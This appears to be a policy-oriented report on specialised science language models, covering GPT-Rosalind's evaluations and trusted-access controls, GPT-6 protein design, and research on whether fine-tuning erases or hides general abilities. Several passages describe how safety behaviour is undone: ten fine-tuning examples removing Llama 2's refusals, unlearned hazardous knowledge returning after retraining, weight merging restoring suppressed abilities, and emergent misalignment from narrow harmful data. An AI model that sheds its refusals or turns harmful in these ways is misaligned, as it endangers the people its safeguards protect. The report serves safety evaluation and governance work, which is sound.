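OpenAI released the first version of GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't name the base model but compares GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. Its largest gain was in choosing the DNA and enzymes needed to clone a gene. On BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data, it scored 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4.

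OpenAI also tested the first version with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict what a sequence does and, in a separate task, write new sequences. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts on prediction, and around the 84th on writing sequences. Taking the best of ten favours the model if the experts had fewer tries. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't show what the biology training added.

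GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June. OpenAI published a system card for it, a document that describes a model's training, test results and risks. For the third version, GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI published a shorter document, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October. The model's name suggests that its base is from the GPT-6 generation. The most detailed evidence on how a GPT-Rosalind model differs from its base is for version 5.5.

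### Gains over GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model was "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5" on data related to beneficial work in the life sciences. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much data or compute this took, so outsiders can't calculate the biology training's share of the total, though they can for TxGemma. Nor can they calculate the total training compute, which some state laws use to classify models.

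The card compares the two models on four tests of useful work. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain in points | Change in tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 | −7% |
| Genomics (GeneBench) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 | −31% |
| Applied research (LifeSciBench) | 58.8% | 63.4% | 4.6 | +3% |
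| Laboratory work (LabWorkBench) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 | −5% |

MedChemBench covers turning a molecule into a drug, including reading chemical structures, predicting toxicity and working out how to make a compound. GeneBench requires the model to plan and carry out a whole analysis of realistic data, including quality checks. LifeSciBench consists of tasks from practising researchers, and outside experts judged it. LabWorkBench tests whether the model can predict how a change to a real laboratory procedure would affect the result.

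These gains are much smaller than TxGemma's. They are closer to those of the medical Llama models, probably because GPT-5.5, like the original Llama models, had already learned much of the subject. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still fails nearly three in four medicinal chemistry problems.

The smallest gains could also be partly chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks in these four tests or a margin of error. If each model had tried each task once, and the two sets of results were independent, a gain of 7.4 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level with about 340 tasks. The medicinal chemistry gain would need about 2,600 tasks and the genomics gain nearly 9,000. The numbers needed are probably lower, since both models answered the same questions and OpenAI may have averaged several attempts. Still, the evidence for better laboratory advice is much stronger than for better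 genomics.

In genomics, using 31% fewer tokens may matter more than the extra 1.2 points of accuracy, because it makes the model cheaper to run and quicker to answer. A laboratory that runs thousands of analyses would notice the difference in cost and time.

OpenAI designed all four tests and uses LifeSciBench to guide the series' development. A developer that improves a model against its own test will usually see larger gains on that test than on other people's. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. If GPT-5.5 refused any of the test questions, part of the measured gain comes from fewer refusals. The card doesn't report the number of refusals.

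### Ability outside biology

OpenAI writes that outside biology the model's capabilities "are comparable to GPT-5.5", and that for this reason the card leaves out results for them.

OpenAI gives no figures to support the claim. "Comparable" could cover a loss like the 1.5 points that TxGemma's Chat version lost on MMLU, or a somewhat larger loss in a subject nobody tested. No scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in mathematics, law or history have been published, though an approved customer could test it in these subjects in an afternoon.

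The claim is plausible, though, because the product needs general ability to work. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* presents the June version as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with a better understanding of chemistry and genomics. In one demonstration, the model turns records of tumour DNA found in patients' blood into an interactive notebook, identifies recurring mutations and focuses on one, KRAS G12C. It then looks up drugs that target the mutation and the ways tumours become resistant to them, shows the mutation's position in the protein's structure, and proposes follow-up work. Biological knowledge helps at every step, but most of the work is programming, searching and explaining.

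OpenAI's life sciences plugin for Codex, its coding agent, connects a model to more than 50 databases and scientific programs, and any user can run it with a general-purpose OpenAI model. A laboratory without access to GPT-Rosalind can therefore use the same tools with a model that scores 1 to 7 points lower on these tests.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is built for a narrow purpose, but OpenAI reports that its observed behaviour is not narrow. The model seems to have lost little general ability through specialisation, so there is little to recover. It remains close to OpenAI's spring 2026 flagship.

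### Why a biology model has a cybersecurity rating

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide what precautions a new model needs. The framework tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm. The first is biological and chemical ability, which can help people make weapons as well as cures. The second is cybersecurity ability, which can help attackers as well as defenders. The third is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. For each ability, the framework sets two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical.

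A specialist model like AlphaFold would need no rating in the last two, because it can't write a line of code. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can, so both apply. OpenAI rated the model as follows:

| Category | Result for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | High, below Critical | New tests |
| Cybersecurity | At or below GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's finding, no scores published |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | GPT-5.5's earlier assessment |

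OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the same self-improvement rating as its base model, GPT-5.5, reasoning that the extra biology data had nothing to do with AI research. This reasoning is sound if biology training doesn't improve the model's other abilities, but weaker if practice at long data analyses also makes the model better at running machine learning experiments, which involve much of the same planning and coding. The gains on GeneBench were small, so any such effect was probably small too.

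OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the same High rating in biology as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and later rated its next general-purpose models, the whole GPT-5.6 family, High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the biology rating doesn't set GPT-Rosalind-5.5 apart from general models. The tests behind that rating show how close GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is to its base. They also cover GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer.

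| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Telling binding proteins from near copies | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that attracts a given protein | 13.8% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

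In the card's tables, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scores lower than GPT-5.5 on three of the six tests, although OpenAI writes that it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but the virology test. The differences are trivial on published protocols (about one question in 108) and DNA design (a fifth of a point). On virology it scores 2.5 points lower, and OpenAI notes that it did not train the model on virology or on creating biological threats.

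The only large gain, 9 points, is on unpublished protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used, then described three mistakes in each and the failed result. The answers aren't online, so a model has to reason from knowledge of how experiments go wrong. GPT-Rosalind also gained on LabWorkBench, which uses private laboratory data too. Together, these results make practical laboratory advice the best-supported benefit of the biology training.

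GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six tests. So on these tests, letting the general model reason for longer raised scores about as much as training it further on biology.

Two of the tests measured design skills, and all three models did badly at both. In one, the model had to identify which of five very similar proteins, all designed by software to bind to the same spot on a target, actually did so. Only one did, and AlphaFold 2's scores could not identify it because they rated all five as likely to bind. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 found the answer 3.1% of the time, even with four attempts, while OpenAI's level for concern was 50%. Picking at random would have given 20% for someone who knew that only one protein bound, but OpenAI did not tell the models how many did. In the DNA test, a free design program that doesn't use a language model beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in most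 cases. The level for concern was beating the program 80% of the time.

For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI replaced both design tests with four others. Their titles refer to the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, an enzyme called SHP2, the entry of coronaviruses into human cells, and the joint evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA in bacteria). The addendum also has a section each on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The base model matters more in this generation because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose flagship of the autumn, meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If GPT-Rosalind-6 was built from Astra, its base model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and only a test could show whether biology training had reduced that ability.

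### Trusted access

GPT-Rosalind runs only on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI decides who may use it. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, that someone in the organisation oversees safety and the prevention of misuse, and that they can keep the model secure. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need the model, take precautions against misuse by insiders, and remove people's access when they no longer need it.

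Access to GPT-Rosalind has expanded quickly, and none of the expansions required a change to what the model can do. At launch, only business customers in the United States could use it, among them Amgen and Moderna. At the end of May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on pandemic preparedness. In June OpenAI opened the programme to organisations worldwide, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and in September it ended the research preview. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories on 15 October.

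GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers some advanced biology questions that a vaccine researcher might reasonably ask but that GPT-5.5 refuses. GPT-5.5 has to serve the public, whereas OpenAI checks who GPT-Rosalind-5.5's users are before giving them access. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is still trained to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI does not apply the automatic filters it uses on its widely available models to block risky answers as they appear. It monitors for suspicious activity, reviews it, and can cut off a customer's access.

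GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses fewer biology questions than its base model, but only vetted customers can use it. A narrow model would be safe in fields where it lacks ability, even if it were given to unvetted users or stolen. Trusted access leaves the model's abilities in place, so safety depends on the vetting, the customer's security and OpenAI's monitoring all working. Anyone who stole the weights would have a model comparable to GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer biology questions.

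OpenAI runs the model on its own systems, so it can also look for use "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". This lets it enforce a stated purpose, which the developers of Meditron and Me-LLaMA cannot do, but only after the model has answered.

Trusted access is not specific to scientific models. In a parallel programme for computer security, OpenAI gives vetted defenders fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model. If a regulator accepted trusted access in place of a narrow model, inspectors could learn little from testing the model about whether the arrangement was working. They would have to check customer lists, security audits and records of revoked accounts.

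### GPT-6 designs proteins

GPT-Rosalind is a scientific model with a general model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, instead describes a general model doing work that used to need a specialist model.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it can stick to. To design one, a researcher needs a shape that fits the target, and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. Researchers have mostly used specialist models for both steps. RFdiffusion, for example, only generates shapes. OpenAI previously trained a separate model for proteins, GPT-4b micro. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the GPT-6 models produced their designs with reasoning and ordinary computer code, without calling on a specialised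 biology model to generate them.

The first laboratory experiment concerned minibinders, very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins. For one of them, IL-7Rα, it first proposed how a minibinder might touch the protein, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the candidates.

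Thirty-five of the 322 bound their target, or 10.9%. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, breaks them down by target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- |
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

Every target had at least one hit, but IL-17A accounts for half of the hits, and one hit for TrkA is weak evidence that the method works on that target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate laboratory campaigns, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

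It is also hard to tell how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the 10.9%, because it drew the shapes and specialised software did the rest. Good software for sequences and screening might get successful results from some mediocre shapes. OpenAI could measure this by putting shapes from a simple program or an older language model through the same later steps and having Onava test those too.

In the second experiment, the language model wrote sequences for existing protein structures. It redesigned the three binding loops of each of six nanobodies (small antibodies) that target an immune protein called IL-4Rα. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound the target. It also rewrote fragments of five antibodies in medical use, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound their targets. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, probably because the model started from proteins that already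 bound their targets. Neither experiment tested a protein whose structure and sequence both came from the language model.

OpenAI also ran computer tests on 14 kinds of protein task. In MotifBench, a model must build a new protein around a fixed piece of structure. An internal research model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On designing proteins with a given overall fold, OpenAI reports 18.9%, compared with 17.1% for the specialist model Proteina. The largest lead was in docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on this task, and the specialist model DiffDock-L scored 50%.

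These scores call for some caution. Nobody outside OpenAI can use the model that did best on most of the tests. oaoage notes that memory may have influenced some benchmarks, and the right answers could well have been in a language model's training data, which includes much of the scientific literature. When discussing its earlier protein model, OpenAI said that computer tests of protein AI are often of limited value because a better score may not carry over to the real world. GPT-6 models are also still poor at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. Showing that a protein sticks to its target is an early step in developing a drug. Later tests would have to show that the protein leaves other targets alone, stays intact, has the intended effect and is safe.

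Even so, the laboratory results are real, and they came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI also sells for writing essays and software. They don't show that general training alone was enough, because "without specialised models" describes how GPT-6.2 made the designs, not what it was trained on. The results would be less surprising if the pretraining data included a large collection of protein structures, though GPT-6.2 would still be a general-purpose model.

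Outside tests of another general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also support this. OpenAI released it to trusted organisations on 26 June, about three weeks after GPT-Rosalind-5.5. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before on three of four sets of biology knowledge questions, and it did very well at running protein design software. OpenAI now tests its general models for research skills that would once have seemed relevant only to a scientific model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites tests in which GPT-6.2 had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, invent new methods for computational biology, and run weeks of simulated laboratory work without help. But two experts in pandemic science who tried to draw new threat ideas out of GPT-6.2 reported that it struggled to combine known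 concepts creatively.

A distinction between scientific and general models would have to separate GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-6.2, but their abilities give little basis for doing so. Both can program, discuss law and help design an experiment. They differ in their customers, in how readily they answer advanced biology questions, and by a few points on OpenAI's tests. The way models are described is no more reliable as a basis for the distinction. The title of OpenAI's protein preprint calls GPT-6 a "universal foundation model for protein biology", and a developer could use that wording to present its flagship as a scientific model.

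## Does fine-tuning erase general abilities or hide them?

TxGemma's Predict version scored 22 points lower on MMLU than its base model, and ether0 can no longer hold a conversation. These results don't show whether the abilities are gone from the weights or just unused. Experiments that distinguish between the two mostly find that much of the seemingly lost ability remains. Long or heavy training does destroy some of it, but usually much more slowly than the test scores suggest.

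### A thin layer over intact abilities

In 2023 Jain and colleagues tested this on small networks whose abilities they had chosen, so they knew exactly what each network could do before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained a small language model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, almost entirely using the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b instead, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

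After fine-tuning, the model did badly when asked for the number of a's. Jain and colleagues then deleted the neurons that did most to suppress the old answer. Removing between 5 and 15 of them restored the old skill and made the new one worse. They also trained a probe, a very simple classifier that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe could still find the number of a's, so the model was computing it and then giving a different answer. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper", a small change laid over an otherwise intact ability.

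Retraining on the old task led to the same conclusion. Models recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps when it was directly useful for the new task, but took about 3,000 when they had relied on the add-one shortcut. This was still modestly faster than a control model that had only ever learned to count b, which needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a.

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned six versions to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist.

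| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six versions fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models were ahead early on, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so retraining for that long could not have been used to distinguish a hidden ability from a newly learned one. The percentages are also rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories.

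Counting letters is very different from knowing contract law. These networks had a handful of cleanly separated skills, and fine-tuning used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining did. Even in this setting, the probe did worse on models that had relied on the shortcut and were fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates, so some of the old ability may have been damaged.

### Scores that return without relearning

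Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and pretrained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 others. Within the first 150 of 62,500 steps, its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

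To see what knowledge was left, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points during fine-tuning and trained each for one pass on half of the old questions. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. A model that had lost those answers would have scored close to zero, but copies taken after the first 150 steps of fine-tuning scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end still scored 96%. They call this "spurious forgetting" and argue that the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply it to the task.

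Large reversals also occurred in real models. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every request in a standard set of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on ten examples that changed how the model described itself, it refused none. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples can hardly have retaught the model everything it had learned from Meta's safety training.

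There is less evidence about knowledge in real models. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence, including programming and mathematics, and its accuracy on some earlier tasks fell as far as zero and then rose again during later training. But these tasks overlap in content, so the model may have relearned some of what it had lost. Zheng and colleagues reduced the losses by freezing the layers nearest the input. In the experiment with invented people, freezing layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. On the eight real tasks, freezing three layers raised the average score only from 47.4 to 53.2.

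Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out a mechanism. Before a model answers, it gives every possible token a score. They split the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts. For an old fact a,

change in scores = c + vₐ

where c is the average change over all old facts of the same kind and vₐ is whatever is left over for that one fact. In a small model trained on invented biographies, c grew quickly and pushed every answer towards those in the new data. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c, the old facts came back almost perfectly. The vₐ part grew slowly and caused a decline that subtracting c could not undo. So the model had hidden its old facts early and all together, and was losing them one at a time.

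The hidden facts could even return without any old data. At first the common shift helps the model guess the right kind of answer for the new people. Once the model has learned each new person separately, the shift interferes, and further training shrinks it. The old answers then become readable again.

Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an openly published language model with 1 billion parameters, using facts it could already recall. They fine-tuned one copy on documents about invented people and another on documents about real products and their makers. Both copies soon failed on many of the old facts. The copy trained on invented people recovered with more training, then slowly declined. The copy trained on products never recovered on its own, probably because the type of product helps predict the type of maker, so the common shift stayed useful. Removing the largest single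 pattern (a change of rank 1, in LoRA's terms) from the update to each table of weights restored most of the old facts in both copies. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

The collapse is worst when the new answers all come from one small part of the vocabulary. TxGemma's Predict version was trained on millions of questions whose answers were "(A)" or "(B)", so a common shift towards those letters could explain part of its loss on MMLU. This explanation is a guess, and Palit and colleagues tested the mechanism on only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B.

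Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared three downloadable medical models with their base models. Two were Aloe models, built on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the third was MediPhi, built on Phi-3.5. Each medical model had very similar weights to its base, and almost the same neurons were active in both when they processed 100 million tokens of medical articles.

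Tanwar and colleagues then removed the changes that fine-tuning had made and repeated the medical tests. The Llama version dropped from 72.4% to 25.3%, the Qwen version from 80.2% to 74.4%, and MediPhi only from 79.3% to 78.9%. They found that models without these changes were bad at following instructions, which may explain much of the Llama result. MediPhi's base was already a chat model, so it relied less on the changes to follow instructions. These results are what one would expect from a wrapper, but they are weak evidence about law or history because both the articles and the tests were medical.

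### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained on chemistry by reinforcement learning kept its other abilities, while one trained by imitation lost some of them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same in four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, MMLU questions or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other two tasks, harder mathematics and two safety tests. Reinforcement learning caused no noticeable drop on these tests, while imitation caused large drops, whether the model imitated answers from a bigger Llama model or correct answers it had written itself before training.

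Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, but it keeps generating fresh ones, which explains the second result. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by imitation forgot much less when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Reinforcement learning also often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but the researchers ruled this out as the explanation because removing the penalty made little difference in most cases.

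Shenfeld and colleagues came to a similar conclusion. In their toy experiment with images, they calculated which set of correct answers was closest to what the base model already did. Training the model to imitate those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how far the training answers are from what the model already does. A correct worked solution can still do harm if its style differs from the model's own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) derives this effect in a very simple model, where copying the style of correct examples also shifts decisions the model had been getting right.

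These studies measure test scores, so they don't show whether fine-tuning erases abilities or hides them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on science questions. Imitation taught the model the science faster than reinforcement learning did, but disrupted more of its old circuits. This suggests that the changes imitation makes are more than superficial, although a disrupted circuit could still be easy to repair.

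### Where training does lasting damage

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% in mathematics but stopped following instructions about the format of its answers. Some of that loss could be reversible, since ignoring a format is as much a habit as a lack of knowledge.

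Better evidence that fine-tuning erases abilities comes from experiments that tried to restore them and did not fully succeed. Zheng and colleagues could not recover the last 4% of their model's facts. Palit and colleagues found a slow erosion that continued after the hidden facts had returned. Both teams trained for far less time than the makers of large scientific models do, so erosion could account for more of the loss in those models.

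How much general ability a model loses depends a good deal on the learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models with 6 million parameters learned English and then Spanish. At the same final level of Spanish, those trained with a higher learning rate had forgotten more English, and replaying English text largely prevented this. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower learning rate preserved much more general ability with about the same gain in the new field. They also tried several other remedies, including LoRA, but none removed the trade-off completely.

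Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put numbers on the effects of model size, data and replay. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including medical abstracts from PubMed, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. As a measure of forgetting, they used the loss on general text, which goes up as a model gets worse at predicting it. Their results fit the formula

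increase in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the fraction of general text mixed in. The other letters are constants that depend on the field. Forgetting increases with more fine-tuning data and decreases with a bigger model or a larger share of general text.

For PubMed abstracts the fitted constants are A = 107, B = 523, α = 0.78, β = 0.45 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens, the formula gives these increases:

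| Model | No replay | 1% replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 million parameters | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An increase of 0.35 means that, on a typical token, the model gives the correct next token a probability about 30% lower than before. An increase of 0.08 means a probability about 8% lower. So replay made a big difference to the small model but hardly any to the large one, which had forgotten little to begin with.

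Applying the formula to TxGemma would be rash because Google's largest version has 21 times as many parameters as the largest model here and trained on over 2,000 times as many tokens. Prompts that end in a single letter also differ more from ordinary text than PubMed abstracts do. The general trend should still hold, which suggests that small models with long fine-tuning runs are the most likely to have lasting damage. But a rise in loss, like a fall in a test score, could come from a shift that further training would reverse.

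Pan, Arora and Ting (2024) found in *AstroMLab 2* that AstroLLaMA, an earlier series of astronomy models based on Llama 2 7B, did worse on astronomy questions than plain Llama 2. Better training text partly fixed this, and with a 70-billion-parameter base, the extra pretraining could improve on the original model. Pan and colleagues attribute the small models' failure to forgetting. Weak instruction tuning was probably another cause, because a model that can't follow the question format will fail even if it knows the astronomy.

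### Merging weights

The next astronomy models dealt with this problem by mixing in the weights of a general model. de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *AstroMLab 3*, built AstroSage from Llama 3.1 8B. They continued its pretraining for two passes through 3.3 billion tokens, mainly papers, and then instruction-tuned it on 2 billion tokens that included 8.8 million questions and answers about astronomy. The result knew more astronomy but was a little clumsy in conversation and with instructions about style. Meta's own chat version of the same base had gone through far more instruction tuning than a university group could afford. So they merged the two. Leaving aside a step that deals with conflicting changes, the merge is a weighted average of each weight:

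W = 0.75 × W(astronomy) + 0.25 × W(chat)

Averaging the two models' weights takes no further training. It worked because both models had started from the same base and were still similar enough, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

The merged model was better at conversation and scored higher on astronomy questions, with 80.9% overall. Meta's chat model can't have contained more astronomy knowledge than AstroSage, so de Haan and colleagues ran a control. They fine-tuned the unmerged AstroSage on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, in the same format as the test, and it scored almost the same as the merged model. AstroSage already contained the astronomy knowledge but had lacked skill at answering questions.

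de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *AstroMLab 4*, repeated the process with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this time replaying general web text during continued pretraining and giving the chat model a 15% share. This AstroSage scored 89.0% on a cleaned version of the test, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 89.4% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released months later. The 8-billion-parameter AstroSage had a similar lead over its base, 81.9% to 75.7%.

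A narrow model may not stay narrow, because merging it with a more general model can restore general ability. Developers often publish the base and chat versions alongside the scientific one, and anyone who downloads them can do the merging on an ordinary computer with enough memory. Merging involves no training run, so it won't appear in any count of training FLOP.

### Knowledge removed after training, and knowledge never learned

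Developers sometimes want a model to lose an ability permanently, most obviously the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the relevant knowledge from a finished model, and they often seem to work until someone trains the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which the knowledge or behaviour came back within a few hundred training steps, or fewer. Even fine-tuning for a harmless, unrelated purpose can bring it back. The wrapper result would predict this, since most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

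O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping knowledge of hazardous biology out of models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how they filtered the training text. The simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

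The standard test of what the models knew has four options per question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that didn't show the options and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each written answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. On general tests, including the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

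The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. The models had no hidden ability for retraining to uncover, so they had to learn the subject from the beginning.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data could use it about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. A model with a search tool may therefore do well in a subject that was filtered out of its training data. This matters for systems like Agentic-Tx, in which software fetches information that the models lack.

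An ability that a model never learned is harder to restore than one that fine-tuning has suppressed. Every fine-tuned model described so far started from a base that had already learned law, history and programming, so those abilities are easier to restore than if they had never been learned. A developer who wanted a model with only narrow abilities to recover would have to leave those subjects out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered one small topic out of pretraining. By the usual rule, each of their models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, twice as much as fine-tuning the largest TxGemma, and they were not meant to compete with the best models of their size. Leaving out most of human knowledge might also make the science worse, if drug models really do draw on what they have read about diseases.

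### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also add general behaviors. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. It seems to learn a general tendency from the examples as well as their content. In a related case, fine-tuning on the ten examples stopped Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests that were not in the training data.

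Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. Fine-tuning a model for medicine or chemistry can therefore change it in ways that show only outside that field. A test of general knowledge would not detect this, because the model may know as much as before.

### A test of recoverable ability

The TxGemma, ether0 and C2S-Scale teams have not reported trying to restore their models' general abilities. The experiments above contain most of what such a test would need, and the smallest TxGemma-Predict model, with 2 billion parameters, would be a good place to start because it needs relatively little compute.

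The retraining data should teach the model how to answer without teaching it the answers. For MMLU, one could train on questions from half of the 57 subjects and test on the other half, keeping related subjects such as American and European history on the same side. The correct answers should be spread evenly across the four letters to undo any preference for A and B. Scoring the written answers as well as the letters, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would also help. ether0 mainly lost the ability to converse, so its retraining data should be ordinary requests and replies on everyday subjects, and the test should use different subjects.

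Retraining should be short, with tests after perhaps 30, 300 and 3,000 steps. In the story experiment, the difference between a hidden ability and a missing one was clear at 300 steps and gone by 3,000. The result will also depend on the learning rate, so testers should try several and use the same ones for every model.

Testers also need to retrain the base model, here the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in the same way, because practice at exam questions may improve its score too. They need to do the same with a control that never had the general ability, or they could mistake fast learning for recovery. The best control would be a network of the same design, trained from random weights on only Predict's drug-development prompts. Training 2 billion parameters on 67 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 7% of what Google used to fine-tune the largest TxGemma.

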